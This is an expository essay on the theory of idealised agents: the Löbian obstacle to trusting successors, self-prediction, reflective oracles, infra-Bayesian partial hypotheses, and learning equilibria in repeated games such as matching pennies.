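Wentworth thinks that when real agents don't fit the mathematics of ideal agents, something is probably wrong with the mathematics. His best example is a financial market. Standard theorems seem to imply that a trader whom nobody can exploit must maximize some expected utility. Markets are extremely hard to exploit, yet even an ideal market need not have a utility function. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will then swap one for the other depends on their trades in between, which may have enriched people who prefer Apple or people who prefer Google. The theorems implicitly assume that preferences don't depend on history. This flaw in the usual picture of an ideal agent has nothing to do with self-reference, and researchers who thought only about self-reference would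 probably have missed it.

Wentworth would also restate the tiling problem, treating an agent that copies itself as a starting point for a model of evolution. One can then add small copying errors, or mutations, and compare the results with how evolution actually goes. He considers MIRI's version, which is about proof systems that prove things about their successors, far too narrow. But a bacterium divides without first approving its daughter cells, so his version leaves out the question Fallenstein found difficult, which is how an agent could have good reason to approve its successors.

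Wentworth went further in a discussion with Garrabrant. He expected reflection, meaning an agent's reasoning about itself, to become much easier to analyze once researchers understood the parts of agency that don't involve it, though he agreed that it would be central to any rapid self-improvement by AI. Researchers would first need to know, for instance, how an agent can reason reliably using a map much smaller than the world, and how an abstract "agent" relates to its physical parts. He would distrust any solution to the tiling problem that came without progress on such questions. By contrast, he thought one could understand a bacterium's agency without fully understanding a human's. He conceded that the impossibility results in logic and computing are good reasons to expect otherwise, and his optimism came from his own picture of how the pieces would fit together.

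Garrabrant wondered whether even a bacterium is free of reflection, since it behaves as if something had searched for the actions that would be good for that same search to choose. Wentworth replied that any reflection in a bacterium is built into what evolution selects for, while a human's model of the world also contains an explicit model of the human. The diagonal argument requires an agent that can represent itself explicitly, so it doesn't apply to bacteria. Bacteria are therefore a good case for working out what goals and beliefs are, but success with them would be only weak evidence that reflection will be easy.

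In 2021 Wentworth expected the field to have a workable general approach within about five years. According to his update to *The Plan*, his main subject at the end of 2025 was still natural abstraction, the idea that any observer of a physical system would settle on certain summaries of it. The total energy of a gas is one such summary, because chaotic collisions soon make nearly everything else about the molecules useless for prediction. He had made some progress and was looking for "the next foothold". He hadn't yet got to reflection, so his claim about it remains untested.

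### Changing the definition of trust

The mathematician Morgan Rogers proposed a more direct way to avoid the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent A builds a successor B, and both reason in a logic L and act only on what they can prove. The obstacle arises because A is supposed to trust B only if A can prove that L is sound. Rogers pointed out that A can't trust itself by this standard either, and concluded that the standard must be wrong.

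Whether L's conclusions are true depends on what its symbols stand for, which L's rules don't determine. A chess program whose rules omit castling can reason flawlessly and still be wrong about the game. Any agent that acts on its reasoning therefore already assumes, outside L, that L is sound when applied to its surroundings. Rogers wanted A to extend this assumption to B, so that A would trust a proof in L equally whether A or B found it. A can't prove the assumption, but it can test it against experience and revise it when it fails. Rogers accepted Löb's theorem and the proofs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, and denied only that they create an obstacle.

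Demski replied that the assumption has to enter A's decisions somewhere. Suppose A adds it to its axioms, which gives a stronger logic:

L′ = L + "L is sound".

A can now trust agents that use L. But A uses L′, which it can't prove sound, so it still can't trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Adding "L′ is sound" creates the same problem for the new system. An axiom asserting the soundness of the whole system, including the axiom itself, would make the system inconsistent by Löb's theorem. If A never uses the assumption, it behaves just like the agents that had the original problem.

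Rogers answered that A and B could both hold the assumption but accept only proofs in L. This works for proofs that already exist, because A can check a finished proof line by line and Löb's theorem doesn't interfere. Delegation is harder, because A has to decide whether to build B before B has proved anything. A can't justify that decision in L, and if it may use L′ instead, then B, which is limited to L, is a weaker reasoner than A.

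Demski later wrote that he had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable. Rogers may therefore be right that a better definition exists. But it would be useful only if it came with a rule for deciding when to delegate, and if that rule allowed delegation to successors that follow the same rule.

### Christiano's middle view

Replying to Steinhardt in the 2013 discussion, Christiano disagreed with both sides. He agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of his result, and was optimistic that some natural formal framework would capture human reasoning. But he said that no framework anyone understood could capture the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He also thought the comparison with program analysis was a bit unfair, because simple arguments like Gödel's show that nobody can prove the desired claims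 about a program that searches for proofs, and it is even harder to prove things about most interesting kinds of reasoning. Steinhardt clarified that he didn't think a problem was unimportant just because people can solve it. He thought human reasoning was so far from running into Gödel's or Löb's theorem that the theorems were a strange place to start.

Christiano's essay describes what self-trust might look like without a proof of soundness. Suppose an agent A can estimate quantities as well as people can, and is considering building B, an agent with the same goals. A can estimate the expected value of a world with B in it as it would any other quantity. The estimate will sometimes be wrong, but A has no special reason to be too pessimistic about B. Christiano thinks people trust themselves in roughly this way, because they have seen that they are usually reliable. He would have an agent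 treat its own judgments like those of a wise colleague, as strong evidence but open to revision in light of new considerations.

He applies this to the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". An agent that learns it gives the sentence 49% has new evidence, because it now knows the sentence is true, and it should replace its old belief. This works if the sentence is about the probability the agent held before it looked, but if the sentence is about the agent's current probability, becoming confident makes it false.

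Christiano concludes that self-improvement is not an especially important problem for AI safety, and that researchers will probably solve it on the way to human-level AI. But he still sees a real puzzle in how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, what exactly it then knows, and how the output of its own reasoning can count as evidence. The reviewer who told Soares that reflection was unlikely to trouble practical systems took much the same position. They saw a real gap in our understanding of how to apply proof to such systems, and suspected that anyone who thought the matter was easily settled hadn't seriously engaged with the argument for it.

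This seems the most reasonable reading of the exchange so far. Steinhardt's examples show that agents can do a great deal without proving themselves sound, but they don't explain what justifies the trust that remains. There may also be no single elegant answer. *We are confused about agency*, a post by a researcher in the field, argues that the existing concepts are fairly good and that agents with limited computing power may need several different theories.

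### Where the two views part

The disagreement comes down to seven questions, which the following sections take up in turn.

- **Can an agent predict its own choices?** People seem to, but no predictor can be right about an agent that runs it and does the opposite.
- **Can equally capable agents predict one another?** If they can, it matters whether they need randomness or unlimited computing power to do it.
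- **Can an agent trust successors that reason as it does?** There are technical ways around the Löbian obstacle, and the dispute is over whether they solve the problem or only move it.
- **Do limits on time and proof length remove the problem?** Steinhardt's analysis tools succeed by giving up on hard cases, and a self-improving agent might not be able to afford that.
- **Do people and working AI systems run into these limits?** If they don't, we would like to know whether they have solved the problem or never faced it.
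- **What became of earlier diagonal results?** Mathematicians and computer scientists have lived with such theorems for decades, and their experience may show how much a theorem of this kind usually holds a field back.
- **Do the results explain slow progress?** Garrabrant counts MIRI's slow progress as some evidence that the subject is hard, while Wentworth thinks MIRI was mostly working on something narrower.

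## Whether an agent can predict its own choices

No program that always gives an answer can be right about every program able to consult it, because each predictor P has its own contrary program D. Another program can still predict D. Since D always outputs the same thing, either the trivial predictor that always answers 0 or the one that always answers 1 is right about it.

An agent that predicts itself is in D's position, because the predictor is one of its own parts and it can read the result before it acts. It can still predict some of its choices correctly. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applied Turing's halting argument to programs that answer yes-or-no questions, which he calls deciders. Any general method of predicting their decisions must sometimes give a wrong answer or return "unknown", though better methods can make this rarer. Lloyd gives the example of a restaurant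 in Santa Fe where he would study the menu at length, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order. This is consistent with the theorem, because she had to predict only one decider.

### Simulating oneself takes too long

An agent cannot predict its own choice by running a complete copy of its deliberation as part of that deliberation, although this is the most direct method. Suppose the whole deliberation takes t steps. Running the copy step by step takes at least t steps, and using the result takes at least one more, so t would have to be at least t + 1, which is impossible. In practice, each copy would start running another copy, and the agent would never act.

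A method might predict a decider without running every step. Lloyd gave every decider a time limit T, which grows with the length of its program and its question, and counted a decider that had not answered by then as answering no. One can predict any of these deciders by running it until its time limit, but no method can predict all of them within time T. If one could, a decider could use it to find what any decider answers when given its own program number, and then give the opposite answer, all within the limit. Given its own program number, this decider would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

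Lloyd concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". His proof applies to a method that has to work for every decider, but a particular agent may have a shortcut. For example, if a man does an hour of arithmetic before ordering his usual dish, his order can be predicted in a second. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, conjecture that such cases are exceptions, and that for most programs, a computer able to run any program can reproduce the output only through some form of step-by-step simulation. They tried several ways of making the conjecture precise but could not settle it, so it has not been proven that self-prediction is slow for the typical agent.

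### Do both sides have enough time?

Philosophers had argued about a similar question in the 1960s. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined a chooser who wants above all to falsify any prediction about his choice. He has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what follows from it. Suppose the information implies that he will choose option a. He works this out and chooses something else, so some of the information must have been false. If the information is all true, then, it can't imply which option he will choose. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help the predictor, because the chooser can derive it himself. Reversing the prediction at the last moment doesn't help either, because he would duplicate the reversal.

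In their 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's argument assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. Each must work through the other's calculations to finish. With enough computing time, a predictor can finish against any given chooser, and a chooser can finish against any given predictor, but it doesn't follow that both can finish against each other. If the predictor runs out of time, it fails for the uninteresting reason that it needed more time. If the chooser runs out of time, it never learns which prediction to defy.

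Scriven might have answered that the chooser has no time limit and waits until he has duplicated the prediction. But then the predictor could have no time limit either, and unless the hidden premise is true, both would calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson did not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Lewis and Richardson were right to reject Scriven's conclusion that some person is unpredictable by anybody. In a footnote they accepted a weaker one, that for every possible predictor there is some chooser it can't predict. The theorem about D has the same form, and this weaker conclusion is enough to cause trouble for a theory of agency. Their solution is a predictor with more computing time than the chooser. An outside observer with a faster computer may well have that advantage over me, but I can't have it over myself. Once an agent finishes predicting its own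 choice, it knows the prediction and needs only a moment more to do something else.

### Forecasting a probability instead

Scriven considered the objection that a predictor could forecast probabilities rather than the actual choice. He replied that the chooser can falsify such forecasts too. If the predictor forecasts that the chooser will pick from the first half of the options r% of the time, the chooser can do so (100 − r)% of the time. This reply fails when r is 50, because the two percentages are then equal.

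The chooser could still respond to a forecast of 50% by picking from the first half every time. A probability forecast is safe only if something stops him from reacting so abruptly. Scriven noticed a similar gap in a result by the economist Herbert Simon, who had shown that a pollster can sometimes publish an accurate election forecast even though voters react to it. Suppose a block of voters switches sides as soon as the forecast shows their candidate winning. The actual vote then jumps as the forecast passes 50%, and there may be no accurate forecast.

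Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way to prevent such jumps. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult and that answers a certain kind of question, whether or not any program could work out the answer. Here the programs may toss coins, and a question consists of a program M and a fraction p. It asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself consult the oracle, even about M. Consider programs that are certain to stop with an output of 0 or 1. The oracle O is reflective if it follows three rules for all of them:

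- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, O answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, O answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer either way, and may choose at random with any odds.

O makes each random choice afresh, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

A program can use O to estimate its own probability of outputting 1 to any precision. It queries O about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and continues halving the range. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the random answers prevent the program from determining the probability exactly, and that this is how the oracle avoids the diagonal argument. Scriven's chooser can't react to a forecast of exactly 50% if he can never be sure he has received one.

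### The program that does the opposite, again

Let M be a program that queries O on whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. M outputs 0 if O returns yes and 1 if O returns no. If O returns yes with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

1. Suppose 1 − q is greater than 1/2. Then O must always answer yes, so q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose 1 − q is less than 1/2. Then O must always answer no, so q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, which is again a contradiction.
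3. The only remaining possibility is 1 − q = 1/2, so q = 1/2. The third rule allows O to answer this question at random, so nothing is wrong.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must treat this program this way.

With definite answers, q can only be 0 or 1. M turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so neither value is a fixed point, meaning a number that a function leaves unchanged. But if q can be any number from 0 to 1, the graph of the function 1 − q is an unbroken line from 1 down to 0, so it must cross the line where input equals output. It crosses at 1/2, which is therefore a fixed point.

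### Why one oracle can serve every program

A reflective oracle must do this for all programs at once, including programs that ask about one another in circles. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists by using a generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem is about a rule f that assigns to each point x of a set X a whole set f(x) of permitted points in X. It guarantees a point x that belongs to its own set f(x) if three conditions hold:

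- X is compact and convex, which means roughly that it has no gaps, holes or missing edges.
- Each f(x) is convex and contains at least one point.
- The graph of f is closed: if permitted pairs approach a limit, the limit is also a permitted pair.

In the proof, each point of X is a complete guess about the oracle O and every program. It assigns each question (M, p) a probability query(M, p) that O answers yes, and each program M a probability eval(M) that M outputs 1. The rule f takes a guess and returns all the permitted corrections to it.

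The corrected eval(M) comes from running one step of M and using the old guess for the rest. If M stops, the new value is its output. If M tosses a coin, the new value is the average of the old values for the two programs that could result. If M consults the oracle, the new value is again an average, weighted by the guessed probability of each answer. The corrected query(M, p) must be 1 if eval(M) is above p and 0 if it is below p. If they are equal, query(M, p) can be anything from 0 to 1.

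A fixed point of f is a guess that is one of its own corrections. Fallenstein and colleagues showed, by following the programs one step at a time, that the numbers in such a guess are the true probabilities, at least for programs that are certain to stop. The theorem applies because of the tie rule. If the oracle had to answer ties with a definite yes or no, the permitted set would be {0, 1}, which isn't convex because it lacks the values in between. A fixed point might then not exist, as M shows. Meulemans and colleagues used the same theorem for a newer variant, an oracle that must match the forecasts of a predictor that itself consults the oracle.

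An agent can also use O to choose. Suppose its world pays $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1, which it values at 1 and 0.75. It can't always find this out by running the world, because the world may contain the agent itself, or others like it, and the run might never end. Instead it considers a program E that runs the world under each action and outputs 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375.

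The agent asks O whether E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then takes action 1 if O answers yes and action 0 if O answers no. Here O answers no, so the agent takes action 0 and gets its $20. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that this question always leads to a best action. If the two actions are equally good, either answer works. Wyeth and colleagues later constructed an agent with consistent beliefs about how it chooses. The next section describes what happens when several such agents interact.

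### What the oracle costs

No program can replace the oracle. Leike and colleagues say this follows from an argument like the one they use to show that reflective oracles don't solve the halting problem. Suppose a program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that O answers yes to any given question. Let T be a program that does this calculation for the question "does T output 1 with probability above 1/2?", then outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. T tosses no coins and never consults O, so its output is always the same, and O must answer the question with a definite yes or no. If O answers yes, the calculated probability is at least 2/3, so T outputs 0 and O is wrong. If O answers no, the calculated probability is at most 1/3, so T outputs 1 and O is also wrong.

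T is D in a new setting. The program M could only query the oracle and receive one random answer, whereas T can calculate the probabilities behind the answer and act against them. Randomness therefore protects an oracle only if nobody can calculate its probabilities. The coin-tossing gate that Moser and colleagues considered failed for the same reason.

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, however, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's probabilities. Leike and colleagues described such a program. At stage k, it takes the first k questions on a list and considers answer probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and rejects any set of probabilities that already breaks the rules. It then extends the surviving sets at the next stage, and if no extension of a set survives, it goes back and tries another.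 One cannot tell at any stage how close the guesses are to the oracle's probabilities.

This may be less of a drawback than it sounds, because the ideal predictor inside AIXI is also only limit-computable in general, as Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. An ordinary oracle, which always gives definite answers, doesn't solve the predictor's problem. It lets the predictor consider a larger class of worlds, but the best predictor for that class can't be computed with that oracle. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor for the worlds it describes can be computed using the same oracle. Anyone who accepted AIXI as an ideal has already accepted about this much uncomputability, and using a reflective oracle also gives them an agent that fits inside its own model.

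How hard the oracle is to compute also depends on how many programs it has to cover. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that for a finite list of questions, if each program consults the oracle a limited number of times and only about questions on the list, there is a game whose equilibria give the answers. Standard methods for finding equilibria then find the oracle. A program like T can't be covered this way, because to calculate the equilibrium T would first have to find out what T itself does, and it would end up running itself forever. This resembles Lewis and Richardson's point that the chooser may not be able to finish.

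A reflective oracle correctly assigns a 50% chance to M outputting 1, but it can't predict which output M will produce, and more computing power wouldn't change that. This hardly matters for agents that don't defy predictions, since the oracle gives a definite answer about an agent that is certain to take one action.

### Leaving part of the model blank

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher associated with MIRI, prefers an agent that doesn't try to model itself exactly. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, she gave two reasons why such an attempt couldn't succeed. One was the diagonal argument. The other was that an agent has to work with all its hypotheses about the world, so each must take less computation than the agent itself, and none can include an exact model of the agent.

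Kosoy's claim doesn't conflict with Kleene's theorem, which shows that a program can obtain its own source code, because Kosoy is talking about a model that the agent can run in time to use. The claim also doesn't rule out reflective oracles. An agent with such an oracle can be part of its own hypotheses because the oracle supplies answers that the agent could not compute.

Kosoy treats self-reference as one case of a wider problem called non-realizability, which arises when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses, as when AIXI meets a second AIXI. Such an agent can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to her approach, gives the example of an agent that assumes a coin has some fixed bias, when the flips actually come up as 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. At the end of each run, the agent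 gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but that side won't appear again until the next run is over.

A reader of that introduction questioned whether a learner must be able to run its hypotheses. Suppose a hidden function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every point is linked to every other, or the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But if the learner asks about a network of n points that are all linked to each other, the first function returns n and the second returns 1, so one question identifies the function. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that a set of hypotheses that people can write down and a learner can feasibly learn is very unlikely to include an exact description of the universe. This seems right about the universe, but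 the example shows that Kosoy's second reason is a strong rule of thumb, not a theorem.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the world. In ordinary Bayesian theory, a hypothesis is a single probability distribution over everything that might happen, while in the simplest version of infra-Bayesianism it is a convex set of distributions. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. The hypothesis is represented by the set of all distributions that make this certain, and the odd-numbered bits can be anything, even a sequence that no program could generate. An agent can't get the same effect by averaging over the set, because the average would be a single distribution, which assigns definite probabilities to the odd-numbered bits.

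The agent gives each hypothesis H a weight w(H) and chooses the policy π that maximizes

Σ w(H) · min over μ in H of E[U | μ, π],

where U is its utility and E is the expected value. In other words, it judges each hypothesis by the worst case that the hypothesis allows.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism* shows how this helps against an opponent who can predict the agent. In its example, an agent called Omega picks one of two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. The player may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if correct and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his own answer has no effect on the truth, thinks the bet is slightly in his favor. But Omega knows both the truth and what Bob would say, and picks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would be right about both, which happens a quarter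 of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has no view about how Omega picks the question. She declines because the worst case for any bet is a loss. If this were her only hypothesis, she would also decline when a coin toss picked the question, and miss an average gain of 5 cents a round.

Worst-case reasoning can also partly replace a self-model. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Kosoy's agent has a hypothesis that allows the predictor to forecast anything, but treats a false forecast as leading to infinite utility. A false forecast is then never the worst case, so the agent plans as if the forecast will be correct. It takes only the closed box and gets the million without predicting its own choice. Kosoy said in the interview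 that this approach fails if the box is transparent and its contents depend on what the agent would do on seeing it full. The predictor can then leave the box empty, and the forecast is never tested.

### What has been proved about partial hypotheses

The clearest results are for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several slot machines. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) lets each hypothesis give a set of possible distributions for every machine. Regret here is how far the agent falls short of the best payoff that the true hypothesis guarantees. Over N rounds the total regret grows roughly like √N, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. Ordinary bandits have the same rate, so leaving part of the world undescribed doesn't slow the learning by much. But the result holds for the average over many runs, and the agent has to know N in advance.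 Kosoy didn't know whether one of the quantities in her bound was needed, and she left for later work environments that change in response to the agent's actions.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) considers models of such environments, including one that makes especially few predictions. It recommends an action in each situation, predicts only what that action leads to, and allows anything to happen after any other action. An agent with this kind of hypothesis would know something about what follows from the actions it intends to take, but nothing about what follows from the alternatives.

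These guarantees are still far from a general theory. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a detailed assessment by someone who studied the theory, judges the general guarantees "pretty weak". It also explains why any guarantee is worth having. An ordinary learning algorithm can do almost perfectly in every environment it was designed for and still pick the worse action for as long as its observations alternate in a simple pattern. The algorithm's designers consider this pattern so unlikely that the flaw barely lowers the algorithm's expected performance, but the pattern might easily occur in the real world. Neither classical learning theory nor infra-Bayesianism handles traps, which are actions that do permanent damage, and an agent that can alter itself can take many such actions.

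Kusum recently connected partial hypotheses with reflective oracles. Suppose a model says that every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, and says nothing about the odd ones. Earlier work had shown that the standard form of Solomonoff's predictor, on which AIXI is based, can fail to learn even this. Kusum's predictor ξ can consult a reflective oracle. To test it, she fills the gaps in the model with ξ's own forecasts, which produces a complete hypothesis ν. Since ν refers to ξ, one might expect it to lie outside the worlds ξ considers, but the oracle brings it inside. For every sequence of bits and every length n, it follows that

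Σ log [ν(next bit) / ξ(next bit)] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where the sum runs over the first n bits, K is the length of the shortest program that constructs ν from ξ's forecasts, and C is a constant. The right-hand side doesn't depend on n, so ν's total advantage over ξ stays bounded forever. The two agree wherever the model is silent, so ξ must learn the part that the model describes. Here the ability to refer to oneself is a help, and the predictor needs no worst-case reasoning. But the proof concerns forecasts and not actions, and it still relies on an oracle that no program can replace.

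### What would show that the cost is avoidable

The program T shows that no exact reflective oracle covering every program is computable. Someone might still find a computable method that approximately forecasts an agent's own choices, shows the agent those forecasts before it acts, and keeps the error small even for programs written to contradict its forecasts. The agent would also have to choose nearly as well with these forecasts as with a true oracle. The finite lists of questions suggest that this is possible for limited groups of programs. The important question is whether one method can handle a group that keeps growing, using an amount of computation that is practical for an agent.

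For partial hypotheses, the corresponding result would be an efficient learning algorithm that loses almost nothing by leaving itself out of its model, in environments that respond to its actions and contain other agents that predict it. A proof that every computable agent must lose at least some fixed amount because of what it can't foresee about itself would be just as informative, and would support the view that there is a deep barrier much more strongly than the diagonal argument does.

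## Whether equally capable agents can predict one another

In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each lay down a coin at the same time. Ann wins 1 if both coins show the same side, and Ben wins 1 if they differ. Ann wants to simulate Ben and match his move. But if Ben is also simulating Ann, her simulation must include his simulation of her, and so on, so neither ever finishes. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which cup is poisoned by guessing what his opponent thinks he will think.

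The standard answer in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player could gain by switching alone. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by doing so. The only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. But the definition doesn't explain how the players would reach that equilibrium. If Ben has mostly played heads so far, Ann has a good reason to play heads and no obvious reason to toss a coin.

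### Learning to play an equilibrium

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players can reach an equilibrium by learning. Their players repeat the same game forever and see each other's moves. Each player starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, the rule that gives the probability of each move after any history of play. Each updates these beliefs by Bayes's rule and plays a best response, a strategy with the highest expected payoff under those beliefs. Neither has to know the other's payoffs or assume that the other is rational.

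The theorem also requires a grain of truth, meaning that each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses. Then, for any ε > 0, there is almost surely a time after which their play is within ε of the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium.

The first step of the proof is to show that a grain of truth makes forecasts accurate. Suppose Ann gives Ben's true strategy a positive initial probability w. Her forecast is a weighted average over all the strategies she considers, so she gives any sequence of Ben's moves at least w times the probability that his true strategy gives it. If her forecasts stayed worse than the true odds, the ratio of her probability to the true one would eventually fall below w. This is impossible, so her forecasts must approach the true odds.

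Once both players forecast accurately and respond optimally, they are close to an equilibrium. Ann may still be wrong about how Ben would react to moves she never makes. But as Meulemans and colleagues explain, Kalai and Lehrer proved that in a repeated game where players see each other's moves, some true Nash equilibrium leads to the same course of play, so these mistakes are never visible in the moves the players make.

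This result is surprising for matching pennies, because a best response never requires randomness. If heads and tails look equally good to Ann, she can just play heads. But two deterministic players can't both learn to predict each other, because then Ann would match Ben every round and Ben would avoid a match every round. At least one of them must therefore lack a grain of truth, so the theorem is useful only if there are players who meet its condition.

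### The grain-of-truth problem

The task is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Players who believe that everyone uses a strategy from the class will then be right about each other.

It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For the repeated game, Kalai and Lehrer considered the class of strategies that cooperate until some round t, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. A player who believes that her opponent uses one of these strategies will cooperate until she expects a defection soon and then defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class. But Leike and colleagues note that if the class also includes tit-for-tat,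 which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

Adding the missing strategy doesn't help. If Ben starts to consider Ann's best response, his beliefs change, and so does his own best response, which may now be outside the class Ann considers. Including every possible strategy doesn't work either, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give each a positive probability.

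The class of all computable strategies is countable, but it also fails, as matching pennies shows. Suppose a program could learn to forecast every computable strategy. Ben could run this program each round and play whichever side it gives the lower probability. His strategy would be computable, but the program would never learn to predict it. A forecaster that can learn every computable strategy is therefore uncomputable, and a player who relies on one may no longer be playing a computable strategy.

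### Two impossibility results

The economist John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that several reasonable requirements on such a class conflict. According to Wyeth and colleagues, his result covers repeated games in which no move is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player gains by seeing the other's move first. Matching pennies is such a game, since whoever moves second can always win. No class of strategies for these games meets all four of the following conditions:

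- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- Caution and symmetry: the class stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- Purity: every random strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which only makes moves that the random strategy gives more than some fixed probability ε. For example, "always play heads" is a counterpart of tossing a fair coin.
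- Consistency: each player always has a strategy in the class that is within ε of a best response.

In matching pennies, the conditions conflict roughly as follows. Consistency requires the class to contain a nearly best response for Ann, and purity requires it to contain a deterministic counterpart of that response, s. Symmetry then requires it to contain the strategy that computes the next move of s from the history and plays the opposite. If Ben uses that strategy, s loses every round. But learnability means that Ann learns to predict Ben, so she could win nearly every round, and s is far from a best response. Ben's strategy is the contrary program D again, with s as the predictor.

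In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young analyzed matching pennies with slightly uncertain payoffs, each changed by a tiny random amount drawn from a continuous range. Ann has a reason to randomize only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her, and the probability of an exact tie is now zero. She therefore plays deterministically, and so does Ben. Either they fail to predict each other or one of them is passing up easy wins. Foster and Young concluded that, with probability one, such players neither learn to predict each other nor approach a Nash equilibrium.

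### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues found a large class of strategies that works. It consists of every strategy that a program can carry out with access to a reflective oracle O, the device from the previous section that answers questions about programs, including programs that use O. All the players use the same oracle. The class includes every computable strategy, because a program doesn't have to use O.

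The class also contains best responses, because Ann can ask O which move is better. If heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her, O may answer at random, which makes her move random too. This is how play in matching pennies becomes random, even though neither player is trying to be unpredictable.

Ann also needs beliefs that cover the whole class, and her best response will be in the class only if O can also handle those beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy ζ that can serve as her forecast of Ben. Give each strategy π in the class a positive weight w(π), and write π(h) for the probability that π makes its player's moves in the history h. The program for ζ makes each move a with probability

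Σ w(π) · [π(h) / ζ(h)] · π(a | h),

where the sum runs over every strategy in the class. The formula contains ζ(h), the probability that this same program made the earlier moves. The program can get its own code by Kleene's theorem and ask O about itself. It never has to run itself, so there is no regress.

If the weights add up to less than 1, the program sometimes fails to produce a move, and O assigns the leftover probability to one of the available moves. The true probability of a is therefore at least the sum above. Multiplying by ζ(h) gives

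ζ(ha) ≥ Σ w(π) · π(ha) ≥ w(π) · π(ha) for every π in the class.

The first step of Kalai and Lehrer's proof requires this inequality. A player who uses ζ to forecast her opponent can learn any strategy in the class, including ζ itself.

Leike and colleagues said that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem follows immediately, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that Leike and colleagues neither constructed the class of strategies explicitly nor proved that it meets the theorem's conditions. Wyeth and colleagues supplied the missing proof for all computable repeated games. Leike and colleagues had also said that every player must know the others are Bayesian, which isn't necessary. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up playing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

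### Why the impossibility results do not apply

The class meets three of Nachbar's conditions but not purity. To show that purity fails, Wyeth and colleagues list all the programs that can consult O as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. They then define a strategy that, in round t, queries O to check whether Tₜ is more likely than not to play heads, and does the opposite. If Tₜ is deterministic, O gives a definite answer, so the strategy is certain to differ from Tₜ in round t. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each makes at least one move that the new strategy would never make. The new strategy therefore has no deterministic counterpart in the class. This diagonal argument, of a kind usually used to prove impossibility, shows that Nachbar's impossibility result does not apply to the class.

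The class contains pure (deterministic) strategies such as "always play heads", but it generally doesn't contain a pure best response. Such a response exists mathematically, but a program with access to O usually can't carry it out, because it would have to consistently replace the oracle's random answers with definite ones. If a program could do this, other players could predict its move and do the opposite.

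Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply for two reasons. First, programs with access to O can describe only countably many strategies and games, so the payoffs can't change by arbitrary real numbers. Second, exact ties are no longer a coincidence. Some programs in the mixture never stop, and O assigns their missing probability, which can shift Ann's beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value.

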